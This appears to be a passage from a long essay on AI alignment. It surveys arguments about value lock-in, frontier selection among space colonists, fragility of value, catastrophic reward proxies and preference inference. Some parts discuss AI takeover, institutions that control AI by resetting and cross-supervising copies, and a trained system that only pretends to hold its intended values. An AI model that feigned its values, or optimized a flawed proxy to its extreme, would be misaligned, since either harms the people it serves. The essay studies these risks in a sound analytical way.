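Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that competition would determine how colonists behave at the edge of the settled region, even though space might seem to have room for every set of values. In his model, "seeds" travel from a settled star to other stars and build colonies, which launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values are diverse or can mutate, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that an unclaimed star goes to whoever arrives first. After enough time, the colonists at the leading edge will be those who travel at the highest sustainable average speed, because everyone else will have fallen behind.

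Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, founding ten new colonies. A rival that launched fewer seeds earlier, or flew faster and lost more of them to collisions with dust, would found fewer colonies but get ahead. Even hastier rivals could then overtake it, until each colony at the leading edge founded only one other on average. If x is the distance from one colony to the next and T is the time between them, the winning strategy has the highest x/T among those that give each colony at least one successor. Colonists who took time to compose symphonies or raise children slowly would fall behind.

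Even a small advantage is enough if there are many generations. Suppose one lineage starts with one colony for every million that belong to its rivals, and its numbers grow 1 per cent faster per generation. It draws level after n generations, where

1.01ⁿ = 1,000,000, so n = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390.

If a set of values lets colonies multiply 1 per cent faster per generation than their rivals, the colonies that hold it grow from half of the total to 99 per cent in about 460 generations. This assumes that the advantage lasts and that each colony inherits the values that produce it. The calculation also leaves out luck. In population genetics, a single new variant with a 1 per cent advantage usually has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established, because most new variants die out while they are rare. Selection therefore depends on a steady supply of variants.

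The number of generations depends on how far each seed travels. If colonies are ten light-years apart, 1,390 generations cover 13,900 light-years, well within a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. If each seed travels 10,000 light-years, crossing the galaxy takes ten generations, and the faster lineage grows only from 1 colony in a million to 1.1 in a million. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly contrasts Hanson's model, in which short distances and many generations give evolution time to act, with long-range settlement, which involves few generations.

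Hanson acknowledged that his model left a lot out. In an email discussion in April 1998, he wrote that it was not clear how much mutation such colonists would have. Another participant, Wei Dai, asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders of each region and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said that someone would have to work out a model. The interiors matter because most of the settled volume would eventually be far behind the frontier. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the colonists' behaviour would depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinated during a crucial era. If they could agree on rules before they spread out, selection might never take over.

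Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued in 2012 that colonists could keep their values without any such agreement. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at the same time. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can behave like the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn to what they care about. Their probes have to carry extra instructions, but a probe already needs a huge database for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman guessed that the instructions might add a billionth to its stored data and slow it by a trillionth, which would put the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts over ten billion light-years.

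A penalty that small would produce almost no selection. If the Locusts' numbers also grew faster by one part in a trillion per generation, they would need about 14 trillion generations to go from one in a million to half the population. Even with colonies only ten light-years apart, a journey of ten billion light-years takes one billion generations. The competition cannot continue indefinitely, because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies out of reach.

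Hanson largely agreed that colonists who competed first and enjoyed their resources later could keep a large share of them, but he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. His argument assumes that the instructions survive billions of years of copying and that the Eudaimonians can defend the stars they have claimed. If defence used up all their resources, they would have none left for the happy lives they had postponed.

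### Settlements too far apart to consult each other

Settlements' values could also diverge without any competition for speed. A radio signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Two settlements 1,000 light-years apart would wait 2,000 years for a reply, so each would have to deal with new moral problems alone. If one decided that digital copies of a person had no rights, the other would learn of it a thousand years later, when a whole society might depend on the decision.

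Phil Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, used divergence between settlements to argue against colonising space. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) summarises the argument, which draws on international relations theory, and advises delaying colonisation for as long as possible. The seventeenth-century philosopher Hobbes thought that people with no common ruler have reason to attack each other out of fear, and no government could police settlements that its messages take centuries to reach. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), Torres concluded that human extinction could become more likely in a colonised universe. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this Hobbesian picture is "largely flawed and unpersuasive", and warned that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human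 flourishing in space.

Whether settlements would fight is a separate question from whether their values would diverge. Distance alone does not change a settlement's values, but it prevents settlements from correcting one another when something else does. It also protects them from conquest and from one another's fashions. Whether isolation helps or endangers a settlement therefore depends on whether the settlement can preserve its own values.

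### How values could last

Under instrumental convergence, nearly every agent has a reason to protect its final values, and an agent that cares about human welfare has as much reason as one that wants to make paperclips. Human rulers and founders have often wanted their values to last too, but they died and could not control what their successors wanted.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would remove these obstacles and make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Lock-in is a state in which some set of values stays in control for a very long time. They leave open whether anyone would want to build such institutions.

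One proposal is to store values in minds as well as in documents. Nobody today can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. A stored mind, whether a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had studied its founders in detail, could consider the new case and judge it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution.

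#### Copying without errors

A stored mind is useful only if its copies stay accurate. If a machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an error that nobody repairs each time it copies a record, the chance that the record is still intact after 1,000 successive copies is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Now suppose the machine keeps three copies, and after every step it compares them and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. The record is lost only if at least two copies go wrong in the same step. If errors are independent, the probability of that is

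3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

The chance that the record survives 1,000 steps rises to about 99.7 per cent. Adding more copies helps enormously, as the table shows.

| Number of copies | Intact after 1,000 steps | Intact after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99% |
| 7 | more than 99.9999% | 99.997% |

Genes have no comparable safeguard across generations, because organisms do not compare their DNA with a stored original before they reproduce. Colonists who made such a comparison could suppress most of the mutations that Hanson's model depends on.

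The weak point is the assumption that copies fail independently. If one step in 10,000 corrupted every copy at once, the record would have only about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, however many copies there were. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Spreading copies out would not protect against a mistake that every copy makes for the same reason, such as being convinced by the same bad argument.

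#### Learning without drifting

Error correction keeps a file unchanged, but an agent that acts in the world has to learn. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and factual beliefs, so new experience can change them. If an AI system stored its values in the same way, they could shift even if every computer it ran on worked perfectly.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest relying on minds that have had little chance to drift. For a difficult decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and let them discuss the case. It could regularly reset the systems that do routine work, and have less experienced systems supervise those that had learned a lot. If some idea reliably made the copies disagree, a cautious institution could keep it away from them. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological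 progress. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some of these methods would be gravely wrong if applied to human minds, and might also wrong AI systems that could suffer.

They concede that institutions which kept doing philosophy might all come to behave similarly if some form of moral realism is true. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could preserve a wide variety of values. This is an odd result for the fatalist, because if reasoning does not lead different minds to the same values, as premise 2 says, then reasoning is one less thing that would change an institution's original values.

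Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They are less sure of this than of the copying, and say the arguments support a probability of at least 20 per cent. Their case also depends on aligning the systems. They think this would be easier than the general alignment problem, because an already dominant institution could use AI of roughly human ability and would not have to keep pace with careless competitors. If lock-in is possible, a developer who succeeded once might not have to keep succeeding for ever, but this does not show that alignment is possible.

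#### Why the past may be a poor guide

History is the best evidence for premise 3, since almost no society has kept its values for even a thousand years. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. He thinks several causes of past change could disappear. Rulers who did not age would not need successors, and people who could design new minds could give them whatever preferences they liked. Once a civilisation had discovered every important technology, new inventions would no longer disrupt it.

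Conquest might also end if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, because whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. The mix of values in the distant future could then depend heavily on who was powerful when those launches became possible.

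A group trying to hold power for a million years would not need to plan that far ahead at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, and each period is twice as long as the last, they have only about a 12 per cent chance of keeping power for 20 periods, or roughly ten million years. If they also halve the risk each period, their chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. If the risk per century stays constant, they will eventually lose power however small that risk is, so lasting control requires the risk to keep falling.

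These methods could lock in bad values as well as good ones. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin, who might have filled the army and the police with copies of himself if the technology had existed. MacAskill expects that about a third of the variance in how well the future could go will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and the reasoning behind lock-in is still speculative. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. Still, anyone who says that nothing could ever lock in values has to explain why all these methods would fail.

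### Could a large agent stay unified?

*God Hates Singletons*, an article in the American magazine Palladium, argues that no singleton, meaning a single agent that controls everything in its domain, could last. Any large agent has to divide its work among parts. Parts such as an intelligence service, an army and a city have different practical interests even if they agree on ultimate values, and a singleton has no outside enemy to force them to cooperate. They would compete for resources and sometimes go to war, and war destroys any value that does not help with winning.

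Palladium adds that pursuing a value successfully can make the concepts it relies on obsolete. Americans in the eighteenth century had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but the society that liberty helped to create has made the idea ambiguous. An AI system told to protect "persons" could have the same problem once minds could merge or divide. Copying the instruction perfectly would not help, because the instruction does not specify what "persons" covers.

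The case also has a mathematical part. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, tried to design agents that could prove they would keep their values and cooperate with their own copies, but ran into obstacles such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. Palladium takes their failure as a sign that stable agency may be impossible. But these results, like those Großmann collects, limit what anyone can prove about an agent, not how reliable it can be.

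The point about factions is stronger, because most large human organisations have them. But people in factions compete partly because they have their own careers, families and survival instincts. Finnveden and colleagues imagine AI systems designed without these, which supervisors could inspect and reset. Some conflict might remain, since an AI system that runs a region's power supply could come to overrate the importance of electricity. Nobody can yet test whether such biases would grow into rebellions.

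Values could also last without a singleton. If defence were easy, thousands of independent settlements might each preserve their own values, and no single agent would have to stay unified across a galaxy. Each settlement would still have to stay unified, but on a smaller scale.

Changing concepts may therefore be the most serious difficulty. An institution could refuse to learn anything that would unsettle its concepts, but it would then stagnate, and unless it was already dominant it might lose to rivals that kept learning. Or it could keep learning and revise its concepts. This would not count as value drift if its founders would have endorsed each revision, but the institution would have to recognise what they would have endorsed. If Palladium is right that no value system can do this, alien values would be no more permanent than human ones. A paperclip maker's idea of a paperclip, for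 example, would also be unstable.

### Unforeseeable values and different values

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), David Roden defines posthumans as descendants of humans, or of human technology, that have become able to act outside the network of people, institutions and tools that now sustains every human being. He calls this break "disconnection". The definition does not specify what posthumans would be made of, how they would think or what they would want. Roden distrusts attempts to limit in advance how strange humanity's successors could be, and he thinks people could find out only by making posthumans or becoming them.

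This supports premise 3 no more than it supported premise 2. To know that posthuman values will differ from human ones is to predict something about them, but on Roden's view some posthumans might still keep promises, love their children or mourn their dead.

Unpredictability does not rule out influence either. It is hard to predict where a boulder balanced on a ridge will fall because a light push could send it into either valley. Similarly, if values can become locked in, the distant future may be unpredictable because it depends on decisions that people have yet to make. It would be beyond influence only if the effects of those decisions always faded. They might fade on Hanson's frontier, where selection would eventually produce the same fast-moving colonists whatever the first ones had valued. But that result requires mutable values, many generations and no agreement among the colonists,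 and people may be able to change all three conditions before they launch the first seed.

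## How much a small difference in values matters

The first conclusion of the fatalist objection is that advanced agents will not share human values. This would be harmless if a partial resemblance were enough. AI systems that learn from human writing already express a recognisable but unusual mixture of human values, so the first advanced agents may have values close to human ones but not identical. The future they build could then be nearly as good as people might hope. But value may be fragile, meaning that strongly optimizing for slightly wrong values produces a world that is almost worthless by the right ones.

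### Yudkowsky's missing ingredients

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thought that nothing so interesting would come about unless some agent valued it enough to create it.

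Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but no desire to avoid repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings that come with discovery, love and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He was not sure this last mind is possible.

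Yudkowsky argued that a mind could succeed without human boredom. Trying new things is useful, since an animal that never did so would miss better food, but an efficient agent needs to explore only until more searching stops being worthwhile. A commuter who has tested every route to work, for example, can keep taking the fastest one. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he considered a peculiarity of how they evolved.

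Yudkowsky wrote that "more than one" possible loss from human values would be enough on its own to destroy all value, but that others would not. His examples work best if the worth of a future is like a product of its ingredients rather than a sum, a possibility that MacAskill (2025) also discusses in *Better Futures*. Losing one of ten equally important ingredients would reduce a sum by a tenth but a product to zero. If each of the ten were instead at 99 per cent of its ideal level, the product would still be about 90 per cent of the ideal, so small errors need not be disastrous even when values multiply.

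### Why similar measures come apart

Between 20°C and 38°C, a warmer bath is usually more pleasant. Someone who knew only baths in that range could usually judge comfort by temperature. But a machine that made the bath as hot as possible would boil the bather. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which two measures agree in ordinary cases but diverge when an agent pushes one to its maximum. It is a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that optimizing a proxy for a goal can lead to results nobody wanted.

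Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong measure of value may correlate with the right one across the options people usually consider. A very powerful agent searches a far larger set of options, where the correlation may weaken or disappear. If it disappears completely, the agent's favourite option is no better by the right measure than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter contains nothing anyone would care about.

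Carlsmith points out that this argument is not conclusive because it does not explain when or why the connection breaks down. It could break down in a mind that does not get bored. Ordinary lives offer little chance to repeat one perfect moment for ever, so such a mind might rate them much as humans do. The difference would matter only once the mind could build the repetitive future it preferred.

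### A mathematical model

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, modelled researchers who train an agent, check that its values are close to human ones, and then let it optimize the world. The model has four parts:

- The human value function, f, gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is.
- The agent's value function, g, does the same for the agent. Training ensures that g resembles f in some specified way, and any g that meets this condition is a proxy for f.
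- An optimizer takes g, some starting probabilities for the states, and a number k for the agent's power, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls, and the probability eventually concentrates on the states that g rates highest.
- The agent's value function is catastrophic if the expected value of f approaches its lowest possible level as k grows without limit. This must happen for every optimizer and for all starting probabilities that give each state some chance.

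In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, N, and both functions use a scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. Training guarantees that f and g disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. According to Theorem 4.1, when humans rate some states above others but none as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if β is at least 1/N. Since a fraction of 1/N is a single state, any misspecification at all allows a catastrophic proxy.

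The proof considers an agent that gives a rating of 1 to the state humans rate lowest and rates every other state as humans do. No other state has a rating of 1, so a powerful enough agent will make the worst state almost certain. If β is below 1/N, the agent must rate every state exactly as humans do.

The theorem assumes that humans rate no state as perfect. If they rate some states as perfect (a rating of 1) and use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other. With 100 perfect states out of 10,000, it has to make at least 101 errors. A proxy therefore has to make more errors to be catastrophic when people would be fully satisfied with many different futures than when they have one ideal.

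#### The railway junction

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People most want both trains to go straight on. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash. The agent rates every outcome as people do except the crash, which it rates 1.

One optimizer that fits the definition is the Boltzmann optimizer. It gives a state x the probability

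P(x) = p(x)e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(k·g(y)),

where p(x) is the starting probability and the sum covers every state y. Starting with all four outcomes equally likely gives these results:

| Outcome | Human value | Agent value | Chance at power 0 | Chance at power 10 | Chance at power 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.005% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | almost 0% |
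| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| Crash | 0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.995% |

The expected human value, which is the sum of each outcome's human value times its probability, is 0.50 at power 0, about 0.26 at power 10 and close to 0 at power 100. An agent with exactly the human values would reach about 0.87 at power 10 and 0.90 at power 100. At power 10, the faulty agent makes the two single-turn outcomes much rarer, which benefits people, but the harm from the extra crashes far outweighs that.

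One wrong rating out of four is a large error. Suppose instead that there are a million acceptable states, which humans and the agent both rate 0.9, and one disastrous state, which humans rate 0 and the agent rates 1. If all states start out equally likely, the disaster becomes as likely as all the other states combined when e^(0.1k) = 1,000,000, which is at a power k of about 138. With a billion acceptable states, the required power is about 207. Making the error a thousand times rarer therefore raises the required power by only 69. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly the agent's power grows, which the model does not specify.

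#### Possible disasters and likely ones

A stricter test does not rule out catastrophic proxies in a world that varies continuously, such as one described by the positions of many atoms. Cross and colleagues assume that training guarantees f and g rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. They prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. They construct it by adding a spike to the agent's ratings at the point people like least. If the spike is narrow enough, random testing will almost always miss it, but a powerful agent will seek it out.

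These theorems show that such proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function "not particularly natural", and they expect that under a strict condition most natural proxies would serve people well. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible value function. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it, so this tendency alone doesn't determine how likely each function is.

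The spike also shows that a "small difference" in values can mean either a large error about a few states, as at the junction, or a small error about every state. The second is much safer. Suppose the agent's rating of every state is within 0.05 of the human rating, and the best possible state has a human rating of 0.9. The agent rates that state at least 0.85, so any state it prefers also has an agent rating of at least 0.85, and therefore a human rating of at least 0.80. This holds however powerful the agent becomes. The danger comes from rare, large mistakes, which are also the hardest to find by testing.

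### Leaving values out and weighing them wrongly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled an omission like the missing boredom in Yudkowsky's example. In their model, human value depends on several attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy covers only some of them. They proved that if the agent keeps increasing its proxy and the world settles into a final state, every attribute it ignores ends at its lowest possible level. For example, an AI manager of a care home might count only safety and cost. At first the residents may gain more from better safety than they lose in conversation. But if the time staff spend talking to residents could go towards either goal, the manager will keep cutting it until the residents are as lonely as they can be. The severity of the harm depends on how low the neglected attribute can go.

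According to Cross and colleagues, Sven Neth said in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this work was insightful but considered too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values. Cross and colleagues therefore studied agents that care about every human attribute but trade them off differently. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such agents would buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Even so, they would never choose a result if they could improve one attribute without harming any other.

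How much people lose also depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. Suppose humans value two attributes at 2a + b, while the agent values them at a + 2b. If there are 100 units to divide between them, humans would put everything into a, for a value of 200. The agent would put everything into b, which is worth 100 to humans, so they lose half. Now suppose the limit is a² + b² = 100², so that each further unit of one attribute requires giving up more of the other. The best result for humans is then worth about 224, and the agent's choice is worth about 179 to them, or 80 per cent as much. They lose less because the agent now does best by its own values when it produces some of both attributes.

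### Agents that do not maximize

If extreme optimization causes the damage, developers might build agents that stop short of it. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the options that look best, such as the top 10 per cent, instead of taking the very best one. In the world with a million acceptable states and one disaster, a maximizer would choose the disaster, but a quantilizer using the top 10 per cent would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, because it would pick from about 100,000 options.

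That protection depends on bad options being rare. At the railway junction, the top half of the agent's options are the crash and the best outcome. Choosing between them at random gives an expected human value of 0.45, which is worse than choosing at random among all four outcomes. Small risks also accumulate. An agent that made 100,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. An agent that acted for millions of years would need a far lower risk per decision, or some way for people to correct it.

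It is also unclear whether anyone would choose to build such agents. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks ordinary buyers would have a reason to prefer them to maximizers, because a maximizer with slightly wrong goals causes trouble for its own user. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI system might similarly try to make a supermarket profitable without trying to reorganise the universe to raise its profits. But buyers care mainly about harms to themselves, so Grace expects them to choose systems that pursue goals more single-mindedly than would be best for society.

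### Are other people just as dangerous?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith applied the argument for fragility to human beings. If an agent with slightly different values would ruin the future, and people's values differ slightly, then most people would be "paperclippers" to each other, meaning that they would ruin the future for one another if they had enough power.

Some people hold some of the values that Yudkowsky warns about. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated perfect experiences, or of life inside simulations. Yudkowsky's argument seems to imply that these friends would destroy all value if they controlled the universe and still held these views after reflection.

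Moral theories that agree about everyday life can recommend very different universes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that run together through San Francisco and then split. A utilitarian and a religious believer both think people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, the utilitarian's theory might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer's might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even utilitarians can diverge from one another. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible, which an empty universe would achieve.

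Carlsmith then asks why reflection should make human values safe if it does not make AI values safe. Yudkowsky thinks that a mind's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but that its final values do not get corrected in the same way. Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to be messy collections of drives that settle into unpredictable goals as they sort out their internal conflicts. Carlsmith notes that human minds also seem messy, and that they change as people resolve their conflicts. Humans start out closer to each other than to an AI, but the argument from extremal Goodhart does not establish how close is close enough.

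The same reasoning applies within one life. If any change in values ruins the future, a person who reads a book or falls in love may become a threat to the future their earlier self wanted, and the only safe ruler would be one's present self. Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

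A novel can slightly change its reader's values, and it would be odd if that made the reader as dangerous as a paperclip maker. This is a reason to doubt that value is fragile in every direction, but it does not refute the claim, because nobody has ever had enough power to remake the galaxy. However, the fatalist cannot treat extreme fragility as a problem only for AI. If small differences in values are always ruinous, a future without AI would be just as hopeless once human descendants became powerful enough, and so would a future controlled by any one person alive today.

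### Ways out and what they cost

#### Small errors may be tolerable

Grace argues that "human values" cover a region, not a single point. People differ, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. A future controlled by an AI system with values inside this region would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other human. A larger region around it includes values that people can live with because laws and incentives restrain those who hold them. Grace expects this outer region to be smaller for very capable agents, since they have less to fear from laws.

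She also thinks that Yudkowsky's examples are about the wrong kind of error. Leaving out boredom removes a whole part of human value, whereas training on a lot of data usually produces small errors. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory in 2009 could easily have forgotten boredom, but a system that learns from millions of examples is less likely to.

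The analogy is good evidence about typical outputs and much weaker evidence about extreme ones. An image generator is built to produce a plausible face. If a program searched for the image that scored highest on a face detector, it might find a pattern that no person would recognize. An agent that searches for the best possible future is like that program if it uses its learned values as a score to maximize. Grace's objection is therefore strongest when the agent does not optimize very hard, or when its errors are small everywhere. She accepts that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

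If Grace is right, the fatalist has to show that advanced agents' values will be far from human ones, not merely different. Yudkowsky's side has to say how close is close enough and give evidence that training will fall short. People who expect alignment to succeed, for their part, need evidence that an agent's values will stay close to human ones in situations that never came up in training.

#### People may agree after reflection

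Alternatively, humans might reach nearly the same values if they thought for long enough. People could then trust one another with the future even though they disagree now. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It also creates a problem for someone who trusts humans but not machines. If reflection can lead people with very different upbringings to agree, it might also lead an AI system that learned from their writing to agree with them, unless the agreement depends on human biology. The fatalist can avoid this problem by denying that humans would agree, but would then have to accept that human rule is dangerous too.

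#### Some desires run out

Carlsmith also considers whether people's selfish desires might "saturate", or be fully satisfied before people had used all the universe's resources. A woman who wants a comfortable home for her family has little personal use for a galaxy, so she might choose what to do with it based on her concern for others. If two people valued the galaxy mainly for what it could do for others, the differences between their selfish desires would matter less.

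As Carlsmith notes, developers might be able to make an AI system's values saturate as well. An agent that wanted only a million paperclips could leave almost everything to others. This would undermine the fatalist's assumption that different values must lead to a very different universe. This answer is less secure for developers, though, because a single unlimited desire could use up whatever the limited ones left over. For example, an agent that had made its million paperclips might keep using resources to become more certain of the count.

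#### No one may be in full control

Carlsmith stresses the balance of power. The fragility of value is most frightening if one agent becomes dictator of the universe and reshapes it to fit its values exactly. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and mutual dependence prevent anyone from gaining that much control. They therefore don't need to know what their neighbours would do with it.

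A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay supports this view by arguing that adding powerful beings with different values doesn't always make existing people worse off. The commenter doubts that people would be better off if the Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. Each person would have a larger share of the power, but there would be fewer others trading, inventing things and cooperating. The commenter admits that this would be little comfort if AI systems were warlike or formed an alliance against humans.

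Carlsmith similarly warns that advanced AI could upset the balance of power. Many competing agents would not necessarily be better than one, since a galaxy divided between makers of paperclips, staples and drawing pins might contain nothing worth having. He concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect themselves but do not need to rule.

This answer removes one of the fatalist's reasons for giving up, because people can work on laws, treaties and the distribution of power even if no advanced agent ever shares all their values. It also lowers the standard for alignment, from an agent that anyone could safely leave in charge of the universe to one that can live with others. But some of the powerful agents would still have to care about human beings, because a balance among agents that didn't care about them could last without protecting them.

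## What aligning an agent to human values requires

Premise 4 of the fatalist objection is that alignment needs a definite set of human values and agents that share it. Either part could be false. Developers might be able to aim at something less definite than a full set of human values. An agent can also care about people without having their values, as a vet can care about a dog without sharing its desires, so it might serve people well without wanting what they want.

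### Reasons to doubt that there is a target

People disagree about euthanasia, eating meat and how much they owe to strangers, and a vote does not always settle what a group wants. Suppose three neighbours rank three uses for an empty plot of land:

- Ana: park, library, car park.
- Ben: library, car park, park.
- Cal: car park, park, library.

Two of three neighbours prefer a park to a library, two prefer a library to a car park, and two prefer a car park to a park. Each neighbour has a clear ranking, but the majority's preferences run in a circle. An AI system told to do what most of them want would have no best option.

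One person's preferences can conflict too. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. They also describe a study in which psychologists asked people what it would be rational to do in a well-known gambling puzzle. People gave different answers, and some changed their minds when the psychologists argued for the other answer. If someone's answer depends on which question came first, it is hard to know which answer an AI system should treat as the real one. Values also change over a lifetime, so a system that learned what a woman wanted at 20 might serve her badly at 60.

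#### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system watches what people do and works out what they want. The difficulty is that people make mistakes, so the system has to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. Suppose a woman orders tea in a café that serves only tea and coffee. Two descriptions fit equally well:

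- She gives tea a score of 1 and coffee a score of −1, and picks the drink with the highest score.
- She gives tea a score of −1 and coffee a score of 1, and picks the drink with the lowest score.

Watching her for years would not show whether she acts on her wants or against them, because both descriptions predict the same orders. Asking her would not help either, because speech is also behaviour. If she disliked tea and always acted against her wants, she would tell the waiter that she loved it.

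The general version is just as short. Let R be a reward function, which gives a number to everything a person might do in each situation, and let p be the planner, the process that turns those numbers into behaviour π. Then p(R) = π. Now define a reversed planner, −p, that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Two people with opposite wants would behave identically if their planners, the processes that turn wants into actions, were also opposite. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour anyway.

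When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and found that preferring the simplest description doesn't help here. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. Some absurd descriptions, such as the theory that a person only ever wants to do exactly what they are doing, are simpler than the sensible one, which has to include a lot of detail about human error. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

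A system that picked the wrong description could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever the system does, it will fall short on some possible set of human wants by at least half the largest shortfall that any behaviour could produce.

The woman in the café may still simply like tea, but an observer cannot deduce this from her behaviour without assuming something about how people choose. Yet waiters infer preferences every day, and people often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", such as the assumption that people are roughly trying to get what they want. They see "no reason for despair", because developers could build a few such assumptions into an AI system and let it learn the rest. Language models may already absorb many of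 them from human writing, though this is conjecture. The assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions can therefore rule out the reversed woman without settling every dispute about what someone really wants.

*Bounded Alignment* agrees with the fatalist that there is no unique set of human values, and it considers a universally aligned AI agent as unrealistic as a universally aligned human being. But it still proposes a goal for developers. An agent's behaviour should be "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. People already expect roughly this of well-behaved colleagues and trained dogs.

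### Four kinds of target

"Human values" is only one way to describe the aim of alignment. Dale and Saad distinguish four kinds of target, which differ in how developers would specify them.

| Kind of target | How developers would specify it | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | By describing what people, or other beings, want | What people would prefer if they had full information | Some people are sadists |
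| Procedural | As the output of some procedure | The result of a referendum | Different procedures can give different results |
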